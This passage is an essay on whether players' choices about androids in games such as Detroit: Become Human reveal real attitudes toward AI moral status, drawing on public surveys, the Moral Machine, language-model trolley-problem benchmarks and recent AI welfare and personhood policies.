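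*Homo cooperans* (2026) shows that better samples are possible. It reports a cooperation game with real incentives that reached 101,123 people in 125 countries and was designed to be globally representative. About two thirds of them cooperated. The game didn't involve AI, but a version in which some people had an AI partner would show whether the contrast between Japan and the United States is part of a wider pattern.

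### When equal percentages mean different things

Even perfect samples from two countries could produce misleading comparisons if people understood the question differently, most obviously because of translation. Karpus and colleagues translated their instructions into Japanese, then put key parts back into English with Google Translate and corrected the Japanese where the meaning had changed. This method, called back-translation, catches plain mistakes but can miss differences in tone.

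Their description of the AI may be an example. The English version said the AI was "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", for instance to be aware of the points each player could earn. The Japanese version said outright that the AI was aware of them. Its word for being aware, *ishiki*, is also the ordinary word for consciousness, and its phrase for being sensitive to outcomes, *ki ni suru*, can mean to mind or worry about something. Most readers probably didn't take these words to mean that the AI had feelings, but if some did, the description could explain part of the difference between the countries. Researchers could test this by asking people in both countries how much they thought the AI could feel.

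The Moral Machine relied mainly on pictures, but visitors could click to read a description of each dilemma. Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis without the answers of those who had and found the same three groups of countries, so translations of the descriptions did not create them. But pictures can also mean different things in different places, and a game like *Detroit* has hours of translated dialogue that players can't ignore.

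People may also imagine different machines when they hear the word "robot". Karpus and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese pictures often showed humans and robots as partners, while Western pictures often showed them as strangers or opponents. But they also cite a review of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in some Western countries, possibly because they have met more real robots and expect less of them. If 40% of people in each of two countries say that robots deserve kindness, one group may be thinking of a friendly cartoon character and the other of a machine that greets customers in a bank. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing the same few machines to everyone and asking about each one.

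In games, local habits can have the same effect. Players who grew up with games that reward mercy may spare every character they can, while players used to harsher games may treat mercy as a trap. A matching scene with a human victim would help to separate these habits from attitudes to machines. In this invented example, players in both countries spare the android equally often:

| | Spare the human | Spare the android |
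|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90% | 80% |
| Country B | 65% | 80% |

Countries can be compared by how differently their players treat humans and AIs. For example, players in country A might be kinder to humans than to androids, while players in country B might be kinder to androids. Karpus and colleagues made this kind of comparison by having people in each country play with both humans and AIs. A general tendency to cooperate would affect both results, so it would largely cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

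People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Some avoid extreme answers whatever the question. Karpus and colleagues checked for this by looking at games in which both players had cooperated. Japanese participants gave extreme ratings of their emotions in those games as readily as Americans did, so reluctance to use the ends of the scale probably doesn't explain the difference in guilt.

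With several questions about the same attitude, researchers can run a more formal test, called a test of measurement invariance. They assume that, for each question,

average answer = starting point + slope × attitude,

and check whether the starting points and slopes are the same in each country. Suppose that two countries have the same average attitude, 5, and the same slope, 0.8, but that a translation makes one question easier to agree with and raises its starting point from 0 to 1. The average answers will then be 4 and 5. If the countries match on the other questions, the odd one out will reveal the problem. If the translation affects every question equally, the test can't distinguish it from a real difference in attitude.

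A single choice in a game cannot show whether countries differ in their views of machines, because there is nothing to compare it with. To show that, a studio would need to publish national percentages for several other scenes, with human and android victims, in addition to those for sparing Chloe.

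## Whether the choices predict attitudes and conduct outside the game

Comparing scenes could show that players treat androids and humans differently within a game, but not whether they do so anywhere else. Researchers could test this by comparing the percentage of players who make a given choice with the results of a representative survey, or by checking whether a player's choice predicts what that player later says about AI or how they act outside the game.

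No published study appears to have linked people's choices about machines in a game to their measured views on AI or to how they treat AI systems. Boch's experiments with *Detroit* come closest, because participants both played the game and answered questions about androids. But the experiments tested whether playing changed people's views, not whether their choices revealed them. Whether these choices predict attitudes or conduct is therefore untested. The best available evidence on individuals comes from choices about immigrants and cars.

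### From respect to rights

The most useful benchmark for US opinion is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Sentience Institute has run in five different years since 2021, with a new sample of adults each time. The table combines its published results with 2026 figures reported by Gault. A dash marks a figure not given here.

| View | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
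| Sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| Sentient AI should have welfare standards | 59% | – | 51% |
| AI belongs in humanity's "moral circle" | – | – | 37% |
| AI should have legal rights | – | 38% | 31% |
| Developing sentient AI should be banned | 58% | 62% or 69% | 69% |
| Some current AI is sentient | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| AI should be subservient to humans | – | – | 85% |

The two figures for a ban in 2023 come from different surveys in the series.

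In 2026, fewer than half as many adults supported legal rights for sentient AI as thought it deserves respect. If everyone answered both questions, at least 33% thought it deserves respect but not legal rights. At least 27% would grant it respect but leave it out of the moral circle, so for them respect may mean little more than politeness. At least 49% thought AI deserves respect and should also be subservient.

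Dreksler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024. More people agreed than disagreed that an AI with subjective experience should be cared for like a pet, but far fewer supported giving it autonomy or civil and political rights, such as a vote. 49% supported "computing rights", such as maintenance and access to energy. People were much more willing to protect animals and the environment than such an AI, whose welfare they ranked closer to that of businesses.

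In the same survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI already had subjective experience at 5%, but wanted to be 67% confident before giving an AI any moral consideration. Most people could therefore deny consideration to today's chatbots and still grant it to Chloe, because her feelings are part of the story.

### Why a matching percentage proves little

A percentage from a game could match the survey figure for almost any of these views, so a match doesn't show that the choice measures the view. For example, 88% of Lagrange's players spared Chloe, and the closest 2026 figure in the table is the 85% of adults who want AI to be subservient. That similarity is no reason to think players spared her because they wanted androids to obey.

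A match is also easy to find among seven figures. If a match means being within three percentage points, the matching ranges cover 41 points of the scale from 0 to 100, so a percentage picked at random would match at least one view about 41% of the time.

Even if the percentages in a game matched those for the right survey question, the match would be weak evidence about individuals. If 64% of a group spare an android and 64% say that sentient AI deserves respect, as few as 28% might do both. In that case, more than half of those who spared the android would not hold the view their choice supposedly expressed.

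Changes over time would make a better comparison. Between 2021 and 2026, agreement that sentient AI deserves respect fell by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference. *Detroit* came out in 2018, and its world statistics may combine choices from all the years since. If Quantic Dream published totals for first playthroughs in each year, researchers could check whether sympathy for androids fell too, though they would have to allow for differences between early and later buyers.

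A steady total would not necessarily make the game a bad measure. According to Gault, the share of adults who expect sentient machines to harm people rose from 69% in 2021 to more than 82% in 2026. Belief in AI's feelings rose and then returned to its 2021 level, so it can't easily explain the fall in respect over the whole period. Fear may explain some of that fall, and players could become more afraid of real AI while still sparing Chloe, who is defenceless in every copy of the game.

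### Problems with the surveys

If a game and a survey disagree, the survey might be wrong. Surveys of the same country have produced very different figures even for a fairly simple policy. In late 2024, 66% of the AIMS sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. A few months earlier, 31% of the public sample in Dreksler and colleagues' survey agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed.

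Part of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated the percentages. Pauketat and colleagues left out people with no opinion, whereas the total behind the 31% includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Among those who took a side in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 43% supported a ban. The remaining gap of 23 points is too large to be chance, even though each statement went to only about half of the respondents.

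The wording probably explains some of the rest. AIMS asks about a "global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", and people may prefer a worldwide rule to one that binds only their own country. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, ten points more than supported a government ban. Some people seem to want companies to hold back without wanting the state to force them.

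Surveys, like trolley games, can leave out an option that respondents want. Dreksler and colleagues asked some people how likely AI was to have subjective experience by given years, and the median answer for 2100 was 60%. They asked others to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level, but didn't let them answer "never". Their median year for a 90% chance was 2075. The two versions gave similar dates for a 50% chance, so the missing option seems to have mattered mostly for high probabilities, where someone who doubts that AI will ever have subjective experience has no sensible year to give.

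Answers also depend on how a survey introduces the topic. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and Ryu (2020) asked 1,270 online users about 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might have. Participants opposed most of them but supported a right not to be treated cruelly. They became more positive after reading either about nonhuman entities that have rights or corrections of common myths about AI and robot rights. The style of the introduction also affected their answers. A survey that asks about "rights" without examples may therefore measure what people imagine those rights to be. Answers also depend on who is surveyed, as the differences between the Ipsos and Prolific samples showed.

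A more basic worry is that respondents may not accept the premise that the AI is sentient. Janet Pauketat, who leads AIMS, said that people react against including sentient AIs "as if they were already here". One respondent wrote that we must treat AI "as it is", as something for humans to control. They may have been thinking of chatbots when answering questions about sentient machines. If many others did too, the survey partly measured annoyance with existing products.

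*Detroit* may do better than a survey at getting people to imagine a sentient AI. A player can dislike ChatGPT and still accept that Kara is frightened, because they have seen her fear over hours of play. So a difference between game choices and survey answers could mean that the game makes androids too lovable, that the survey fails to get people to imagine a sentient AI, or both. Researchers could find out by asking survey respondents which machine they had in mind and whether they believed it could feel.

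### Predicting what the same player says later

Data on individuals would show how much a choice reveals about the player who made it, which depends partly on how popular the choice is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 players, 640 think sentient AI deserves respect. Of these, 95% spare Chloe, compared with 75% of the other players.

| | Spare Chloe | Shoot Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Think sentient AI deserves respect | 608 | 32 |
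| Do not think so | 270 | 90 |

In total, 88% of players spare Chloe, as in Lagrange's sample. Of those who spare her, 69% hold the view, only slightly more than the 64% in the whole group, but only 26% of those who shoot her hold it. Because nearly everyone spares Chloe, that choice does little to help predict a player's view. Shooting her is much more informative, at least if the player wasn't just curious or looking for information. Researchers who want to predict views should therefore look for scenes that divide players more evenly.

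A study with about 90 players would detect a link as strong as the one in this example about 80% of the time. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 equally often would require about 200 players. Both of Boch's experiments were much smaller, so they would probably have missed a weak link even if they had tested for one.

The indirect evidence that choices in games predict attitudes and conduct outside them is mixed. In Dickinson's experiment, hypothetical answers partly predicted choices with real stakes years later, but Hodge and colleagues found at most a weak link between students' moral values and their choices in a game. Neither study involved machines that might have moral status, and players' views on androids may be less settled than their views on stealing or killing.

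Quantic Dream might be able to run the test without recruiting anyone. *Detroit* includes a player survey and records players' choices, so the studio could compare the two if it stores them under the same account. But the survey questions that CGMagazine reports don't cover moral status, so the studio would first need to add one that does.

CGMagazine also reports that 83% of the reviewers and influencers who took the survey before release said no moment in the game had resonated with them personally. This contrasts with the high immersion scores from Lagrange's fans. If ordinary players are more like the reviewers, many of their choices may have little to do with what they care about outside the game.

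The timing of the questions also matters. A player who spares Chloe may afterwards think, "I saved her, so I must care about androids." The choice would then predict the player's later answers because it helped produce them. To rule this out, researchers would need to ask about AI before the game and again some months after it, and check whether the choice predicts the later answers better than the earlier answers do. They should also keep the later survey separate from the game, so that players don't answer as fans of Kara.

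### Swiss votes on citizenship

The strongest evidence that imagined choices can predict real ones comes from Switzerland. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens, and voters received an official description of the applicants beforehand. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked a representative sample from the same population to judge imaginary applicants with similar descriptions. They compared how much each attribute, such as country of origin, affected the survey answers with how much it affected the votes.

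The researchers tried several formats, including short written portraits and conjoint experiments. The most accurate was a conjoint experiment that showed two applicants side by side, with estimates that were on average within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. For example, if coming from one country instead of another had raised an applicant's rejection rate by 20 points in the referendums, this format would typically have shown an increase of about 18 to 22 points.

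This accuracy concerns only the effects of attributes, and a survey could still overstate support for every applicant equally. Similarly, in choices about machines, the effect of a pleading voice or a human-like body may carry over to real decisions even when the percentage of players who spare the android does not.

The Swiss survey also matched the real vote more closely than a game could. Its respondents came from the population that had voted, read the kind of information that voters had read, and made the same kind of decision. A player of *Detroit* may live anywhere and decides whether to shoot someone, not whether to approve an application. The conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues on artificial beings is closer to the Swiss design, but its respondents judged which being it would be more wrong to harm, and there have been no real votes on such beings to compare their answers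 with.

Swiss voters also gave up nothing of their own, or at least nothing immediate, when they approved an applicant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that game choices could predict votes on AI policy than that they could predict personal sacrifices.

### Approving of a car and buying one

People's judgments about what is right can differ greatly from what they want for themselves. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online studies about self-driving cars in situations where either passengers or pedestrians could be saved, but not both. In one study, 76% of participants thought it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants generally wanted other people to buy cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

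Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring such sacrifices. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at a median of 59 without such a law and 21 with one. All the potential victims were human, so the studies provide no direct evidence about attitudes to the moral status of machines.

The gap is between what participants approved of and what they said they would buy. Nobody bought a car, and actual purchases could differ from either. For example, price might matter so much to buyers that few would ask how the car handles dilemmas.

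The participants may have been sincere. A person can think that everyone would be better off with cars that minimise deaths and still not want to be the one who dies. People's attitudes to AI could differ from their conduct in the same way. Someone might believe that companies shouldn't delete sentient assistants, but subscribe to the cheapest service even if it deletes them every night. Another person might support a right for AI to refuse work, but switch to a competitor the first time an assistant refused.

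Sparing an android in a game resembles approving of the self-sacrificing car more than buying one.

### How people treat AI systems

Few studies measure how people treat AI systems in daily life. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 4% of the nationally representative sample said they had directly witnessed robot abuse, and 13% had seen it in a video or other visual media. These figures cover what people saw, not what they did. They also depend on what people call abuse, because someone who sees nothing wrong with kicking a robot may not report it as abuse.

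Researchers could also observe how people treat companion chatbots. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Their treatment of companions matters most, but they aren't typical of the public, because they have already chosen to use AI in this way. To test whether game choices predict this treatment, researchers could invite both companion users and other chatbot users to play a scene with an android, then ask permission to study their chat logs. The logs would show whether people insult the chatbot, apologise to it or stop when it objects, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on participants' memories.

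Courtesy in the logs would still be ambiguous evidence of moral concern, because some people say "please" to a chatbot out of habit and others because they think it improves the answers. Comparing how people treat chatbots that do and don't seem to have feelings would help, as it would in a game.

Even a real link between choices in the game and behavior in the logs might be of little use for predicting what a particular person will do. Suppose that 12% of players shoot Chloe, 5% of all players regularly insult chatbots, and shooters are three times as likely as other players to do so. Then about 12% of shooters would regularly insult chatbots, compared with 4% of those who spared her. Most shooters would still not regularly insult chatbots, and 71% of the people who did would have spared Chloe.

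Other people's opinions may further weaken the link between choices in a game and conduct outside it. Gault reports that almost 70% of AIMS respondents agreed that most people important to them think robots and AIs cannot have feelings. Someone who spares an android while playing alone may not want to defend a chatbot in front of friends who would laugh. Colleagues being able to read conversations with an AI assistant at work may also lead someone who enjoys shooting androids to be polite to it.

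It is also unclear whether people become more or less sympathetic to AI as they use it more. Gault writes that "the more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it", but the survey results in the article show only that attitudes worsened over years in which AI use grew, not that the heaviest users became the most hostile. In the 2024 data, people with more exposure to AI tended to show more moral concern for it, and Pauketat and colleagues' results imply that they also felt less threatened. But people with more kinds of experience with AI, such as conversations with it, seem to have felt more threatened. None of these results shows that using AI changes attitudes, since people who already like machines may seek them out.

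The public's average attitude may also become less informative. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the AIMS researchers, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and people who flatly oppose it. The average could stay the same even as the public split into two groups that would treat a chatbot in opposite ways.

### When a company retires a model

Some people act on their attachment when a company withdraws an AI model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but users protested and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Protesting takes effort and subscribing costs money, so these actions look more like real sacrifices than any choice in *Detroit* does.

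But subscribers were paying for access to a product, whether or not they thought it could feel. Some had built their work around the model, and others missed its style or company. They resemble the players who asked for a new Chloe after freeing the old one. Their behaviour is evidence of how much they valued the model, but it could be evidence of moral concern only in those who thought the model itself would lose something.

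A company could separate these motives by offering users two ways to spend $5 when it retires a model. One would buy another month of conversations. The other would keep the model running in an environment the company said was good for it, but the user could never talk to it again. Paying only for the conversations would show what users wanted for themselves, while paying for the other option would mean giving something up for the model's sake, provided they believed it could benefit. If players who had spared Chloe even though it set back their progress in the game chose the second option more often than other players did, that would be the first good evidence that such in-game choices predict concern for real AI.

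### Support for AI personhood

Researchers might also use game data to predict how people would vote on the legal status of AI. Idaho and Utah already have laws denying AI legal personhood. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,061 US adults, roughly a third of participants endorsed granting sentient AI personhood and standing to sue, assuming such AI existed.

This is close to the 31% who supported legal rights in the 2026 AIMS survey, but supporting personhood doesn't always mean believing in moral status. Corporations, which were also among the groups in the survey, are legal persons, although nobody thinks they feel pain. Someone might want AI to be a legal person so that its victims could sue it. Most of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents thought an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions, and personhood might seem a natural way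 to make it so.

Opposition to personhood is just as ambiguous. A voter may reject it because they think that no current AI can feel, that companies could use it to escape responsibility, or that a law against cruelty would be enough. Any of these voters could have spared every android in *Detroit*. Consistent with this, Lima and colleagues' participants opposed most rights for machines but wanted to protect them from cruelty.

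A referendum on AI personhood would allow something like the Swiss comparison. Before the vote, researchers could survey a random sample of voters about several versions of the proposal, such as with and without a requirement that the AI be sentient. The same people would also play a scene with an android. After the vote, researchers could ask them how they had voted. If the survey answers predicted the votes and the choices in the game did not improve the prediction, there would be little reason to use the game for this purpose.

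## The use of choice data in policy and in setting machine values

Researchers can turn people's choices into rules without a referendum by feeding the choices to a program that then makes its own decisions. This is a form of value specification, which means deciding and writing down which values an AI system should act on. The best-documented example uses answers from the Moral Machine, whose potential victims were all humans or pets, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure what people think of machines.

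### From clicks to a decision rule

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that decides whom a self-driving car should spare, built from about 18.3 million answers by 1.3 million respondents. Each respondent saw only a tiny fraction of the possible accidents, so the program estimates what they would have chosen in the rest.

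It describes each option by 23 features, such as the number of girls or dogs involved, and gives every visitor a weight for each feature. A visitor's score for an option is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The probability that the visitor prefers option *x* to option *z* is then

Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. The program looks for the weights that make the visitor's actual answers most likely.

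The system then averages the weights of all the visitors. In a new case, it picks the option with the highest score on the averaged weights. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, the common voting rules would all accept this option as a winner, so there is no need to choose among them. The system averages the weights in advance because a car with failed brakes doesn't have time to run 1.3 million models. It is meant to act only in cases that neither engineering nor the law has settled.

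In 3,000 test cases with two options, the averaged model agreed with a fuller vote among the visitors' separate models 98.2% of the time. This shows that averaging loses little, but it doesn't show that the choices are right. Nor does it show that visitors would make them, because the fuller vote relies on the same estimated weights. Visitors gave about 14 answers each, which is too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simulation with ten features and 30 answers per voter, the estimated weights produced the correct winner 84% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues cite later work that reduces this problem by pooling information across voters.

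### How a shared bias becomes a rule

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may have been hasty or poorly informed, but expect much of this noise to cancel out. Mistakes that most people share do not cancel out, however, because they go in the same direction.

Suppose that a rescue service uses the same method to decide which of two robots to carry out of a fire. Three people have played a game about saving robots, and their choices imply these weights:

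| Player | Evidence that the robot feels | Cute face |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

One robot is plain but shows strong evidence of feeling, so it scores 2. The other has a cute face and shows no sign of feeling, so it scores 3, and the service saves it. All three players might say, if asked, that looks shouldn't matter. The rule would then violate a principle that all three accept, and adding a million players with the same average weights would not change the rule. If the weights for a cute face had been −2, 0 and 2, they would have cancelled out and the service would have saved the plain robot.

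Something similar could have happened with the Moral Machine, whose visitors favoured high-status characters in their choices but mostly not on the sliders. Awad and colleagues say that people would probably be unhappy if anyone acted on this bias.

The method also turns weak preferences into strict ones. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), a review of the dispute over the Moral Machine, gives the effect of being female as 0.12, which means that visitors spared women over men about 56% of the time. If the averaged weights lean the same way, the program will always save the woman when the two options are otherwise identical.

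Averaging can overrule a majority. If three players' weights for a cute face were −1, −1 and 5, the average would be 1, and the service would choose a cute robot over an otherwise identical plain one, although two of the three players leaned against cute robots. In the fuller vote, the cute robot would lose, with about 44%. The 98.2% figure suggests that such reversals were rare for cars. They could be more common for AI if, as Anthis expects, the public becomes more divided.

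Designers could remove a bias toward cute faces by deleting that feature from the data, but the choice data don't show whether they should. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. Designers therefore make some of the moral decisions themselves when they choose which features to include.

Some of the same researchers used the method with better-informed voters when they worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, on deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the subject and were affected by the results. Many compared up to 100 pairs, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Assembling such a group is harder for rules about AI welfare, because the parties with the most at stake might be the AI systems.

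### Game votes as a yardstick for language models

Researchers have also used choice data to grade language models. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put Moral Machine dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. They call the human answers the "ground truth" for alignment, but warn that these answers describe what people chose, not what a system should do.

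"Aligned" here means close to the human percentages on six preferences: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness and social status. The misalignment score is

√(Σ(*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)²),

where *mᵢ* is how often the model spares one side, such as humans over pets, and *hᵢ* is how often people do. The score runs from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points on each preference. Alignment was about as good in languages with few speakers as in those with many. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking matters less now than the method.

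GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it gave nearly the same answer every time. For example, it always saved humans over pets, while visitors did so about 79% of the time, based on the effect of 0.58 that Paulo and colleagues report. A model can therefore get a worse score for applying a principle consistently. A model that always saved humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but ignored age, sex, fitness and status, would score about 0.45 on the worldwide averages. A model that favoured the young and the high-status exactly as often as visitors did could score a perfect 0.

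The models also tended to avoid a clear answer, so Jin and colleagues supplied the start of one, saying that the car "should save" somebody. A model that would otherwise have declined to rank the victims therefore had to choose, as did a visitor who wanted a third option.

Ding and colleagues compared 14 newer models with the votes from *Absurd Trolley Problems*. They measured how far each model's decisions diverged from the vote shares under different instructions, such as to follow utilitarianism or the law. The models came closest to the votes when asked for fairness and equality, and diverged most when asked for utilitarianism. Without any such instruction, the best two models matched the majority only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

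About half of the models pulled the lever to save the five sentient robots, compared with 15% of players. If players' choices are the standard, those models were out of line with the public. However, the item as printed in the study omits the human on the other track, so if the models received that wording, it may have given them no reason not to save the robots. Even with the full wording, a model that matched the players' choices would reproduce only their ranking of robots below humans, which doesn't show whether they thought robots had moral status.

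The human data used to judge a model's choices are also easy to misread. Ding and colleagues write that 82% of the public favours self-sacrifice, but their table shows that only 38% of players gave up their own lives to save five people. A model that sacrificed itself would therefore agree with most of the public according to the text, but not according to the table.

### The dispute over crowdsourcing

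Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who created the Moral Machine, argue in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that experts should make the rules for self-driving cars but should know what the public prefers. Even experts who reject those preferences need to know them, because they will have to explain why. When experts can't agree, public preferences might break the tie. The researchers do not want anyone to program cars directly from the website's totals. They say the answers are not sufficient on their own, partly because the website restricted what visitors could say.

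In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team calls this role "modest yet valuable" and warns that the visitors were not a representative sample. It also points out that opinion polls often leave out people's reasons and that official consultations mostly attract those who already follow the issue.

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019), in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, a letter to *Nature*, rejected the use of the data for policy. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because one can deny that the totals are a basis for policy and still want a regulator to have seen them. In practice they disagree about how much weight the regulator should give the totals, and describing that weight as "modest" doesn't settle the disagreement.

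In *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* (The Conversation), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Colin Klein ask for better information. They argue that quick clicks record what people think before they have used their judgment, and don't measure how strongly they prefer one outcome. Suppose a car must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If a child's life has *c* times the weight of a pensioner's, the car should protect the child only when 0.1 × *c* is greater than 0.5, which means *c* is above 5. A majority for the child in the Moral Machine suggests only that *c* is above 1.

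The same problem is worse for decisions about AI, because it is also uncertain whether there is a victim at all. A company might have to weigh a 2% chance that its chatbot suffers against a definite inconvenience to users. It can't learn from the number of players who spared Chloe how bad the suffering would have to be to justify the inconvenience.

Lazar and Klein also argue that adding up preferences can't replace democratic participation, in which people must justify their choices to each other. A driver couldn't defend killing someone by pointing out that most people would have done the same.

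Harsher critics object to the whole project. *Why the moral machine is a monster*, a 2019 critique, summarises the recorded preferences as favouring the fit and wealthy and sacrificing people who are old, overweight or homeless. The philosopher John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), attacks the idea of finding out what "public morality" prefers and programming cars to match. Harris compares this to polling people on what shape they would like the earth to be and treating the result as geography.

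Paulo and colleagues reply that democratic lawmaking can reasonably consider people's preferences, within constitutional limits. They add that research has not found professional philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. But they make an exception for majorities that turn against a specific minority. In a country where 70% of people are elderly, a vote to save the elderly over the young would not show that doing so was right.

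I think this exception matters more for AI than for cars, because everyone who plays *Detroit* or answers a survey is human. Polls about machines are least trustworthy as a moral guide if some machines do have moral status, because the polls then measure how much one group thinks another should count, without including anyone from the second group.

### The German rule

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote its rules before the Moral Machine results came out. The transport minister appointed the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They met in plenary session five times, questioned outside experts and took test drives. In their report, they describe no survey of the public.

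The commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits choosing victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Moral Machine visitors spared the young about three times as often as the elderly, so a program that copied their choices would break the rule. The public may disagree with the commission less than this suggests, since most people in Bigman and Gray's experiment chose equal treatment when it was offered. But on age, the result depended heavily on how the researchers worded that option.

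The ninth rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Behavioral Scientist describes this as an attempt to combine two contradictory views, and cites it as a case where public preferences could help. Those preferences could show which interpretation people would accept more readily, but not which is right.

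The seventh rule, which bears more directly on machines, requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. Robots are legally property, so a car would have to destroy a robot to save a pedestrian from a broken arm, even if the robot could suffer. Most players of *Absurd Trolley Problems* also chose to save a human over five robots, but the human would otherwise have died. Their votes don't show whether they would accept a robot's destruction to prevent a minor injury.

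### What opinion can decide about AI

Harris's comparison with the flat earth is debatable for cars, because it is unclear whether there is a fact about whom a car should save that doesn't depend on anyone's values. The comparison is much stronger for whether a particular AI system can suffer, because neither public ridicule of the idea nor players' choices to free androids affect whether a chatbot feels pain. Evidence would have to come from research on how the system works and on what consciousness requires.

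Whether the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status is a moral question that science alone can't answer. Public opinion may deserve some weight in answering it, for the reasons Paulo and colleagues give, but only if people have understood the question. A player who spared Chloe to earn a trophy has not expressed a view on that question.

Opinion has a clearer role once a government or company has to act, in at least three ways:

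- **Legitimacy:** People have a claim to a say in the laws they live under. If a government restricts how they may use software they have paid for, it owes them reasons they could accept.
- **Compliance:** A ban on tormenting chatbots would apply mostly to private conversations, where enforcement is difficult and intrusive. It would work far better if most users thought the ban made sense.
- **Priorities:** Money for research on AI welfare could go to hospitals or animal shelters instead. Voters may reasonably disagree about how much to spend on a small chance of preventing a great deal of suffering.

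Game data could help a little in predicting whether people would comply with rules on how they treat machines. If players treat pleading machines gently even when they gain nothing by it, a rule against cruelty to such machines may meet less resistance than a rule against deleting them. A survey that described both rules would test this more directly.

### What developers and legislatures have done

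Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August, it let two Claude models end conversations in its chat application in rare cases of persistent abuse. In November 2025, it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

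These decisions rested mainly on the possibility that the models matter morally, and on tests of the models. Before Anthropic gave them the ability to end conversations, it studied which tasks Claude avoided and how it responded to abuse, so it measured the model's preferences and not the public's. Users' attachment to old models was one of its reasons for preserving them, but paying customers are not a sample of the public.

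A poll might have weighed against letting a model leave a conversation. Before giving an AI any moral consideration, the median respondent in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues wanted far more confidence that it had subjective experience than Anthropic claims to have. But the survey did not ask about precautions as easy as this one, and many respondents might have accepted one.

Others in the industry want to move in the opposite direction. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, partly because users would start to campaign for their rights. He treats public sympathy for machines as a risk to manage, regardless of what the machines feel.

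Legislatures have mostly tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. In 2025, an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from legal personhood, marriage and owning property.

The ban on personhood is a policy choice, and surveys suggest that most Americans would support it. The declaration that AI systems are not sentient is a factual claim, and neither a legislature's vote nor players' choices can determine whether it is true. The declaration may be meant only to keep courts from reopening the question, but it would also apply to future systems, whatever researchers later discovered about them.

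Game choices appear to have played no part in any of these decisions. The developers could have used such choices more easily than the legislators, because setting a model's values already relies on human judgments about which answers are better. A company could train a model on players' choices about androids, but the model would then learn the effects of faces, trophies and plots along with any moral views the choices reflect.

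### Panels and public constitutions

Deliberative methods are meant to show what people think after they have learned about a question and discussed it. In a citizens' panel, organisers invite people at random, choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population, and give them time with experts and each other. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a chair, spent several weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Its recommendations led to a referendum in 2018 that changed the constitution.

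A panel on AI could hear from researchers who disagree about machine consciousness, so its members would at least know the evidence. It could also separate questions that a game combines, such as whether a system feels, what follows if it does, and who should bear the burden. Its members would have to give each other reasons for their views, as Lazar and Klein recommend.

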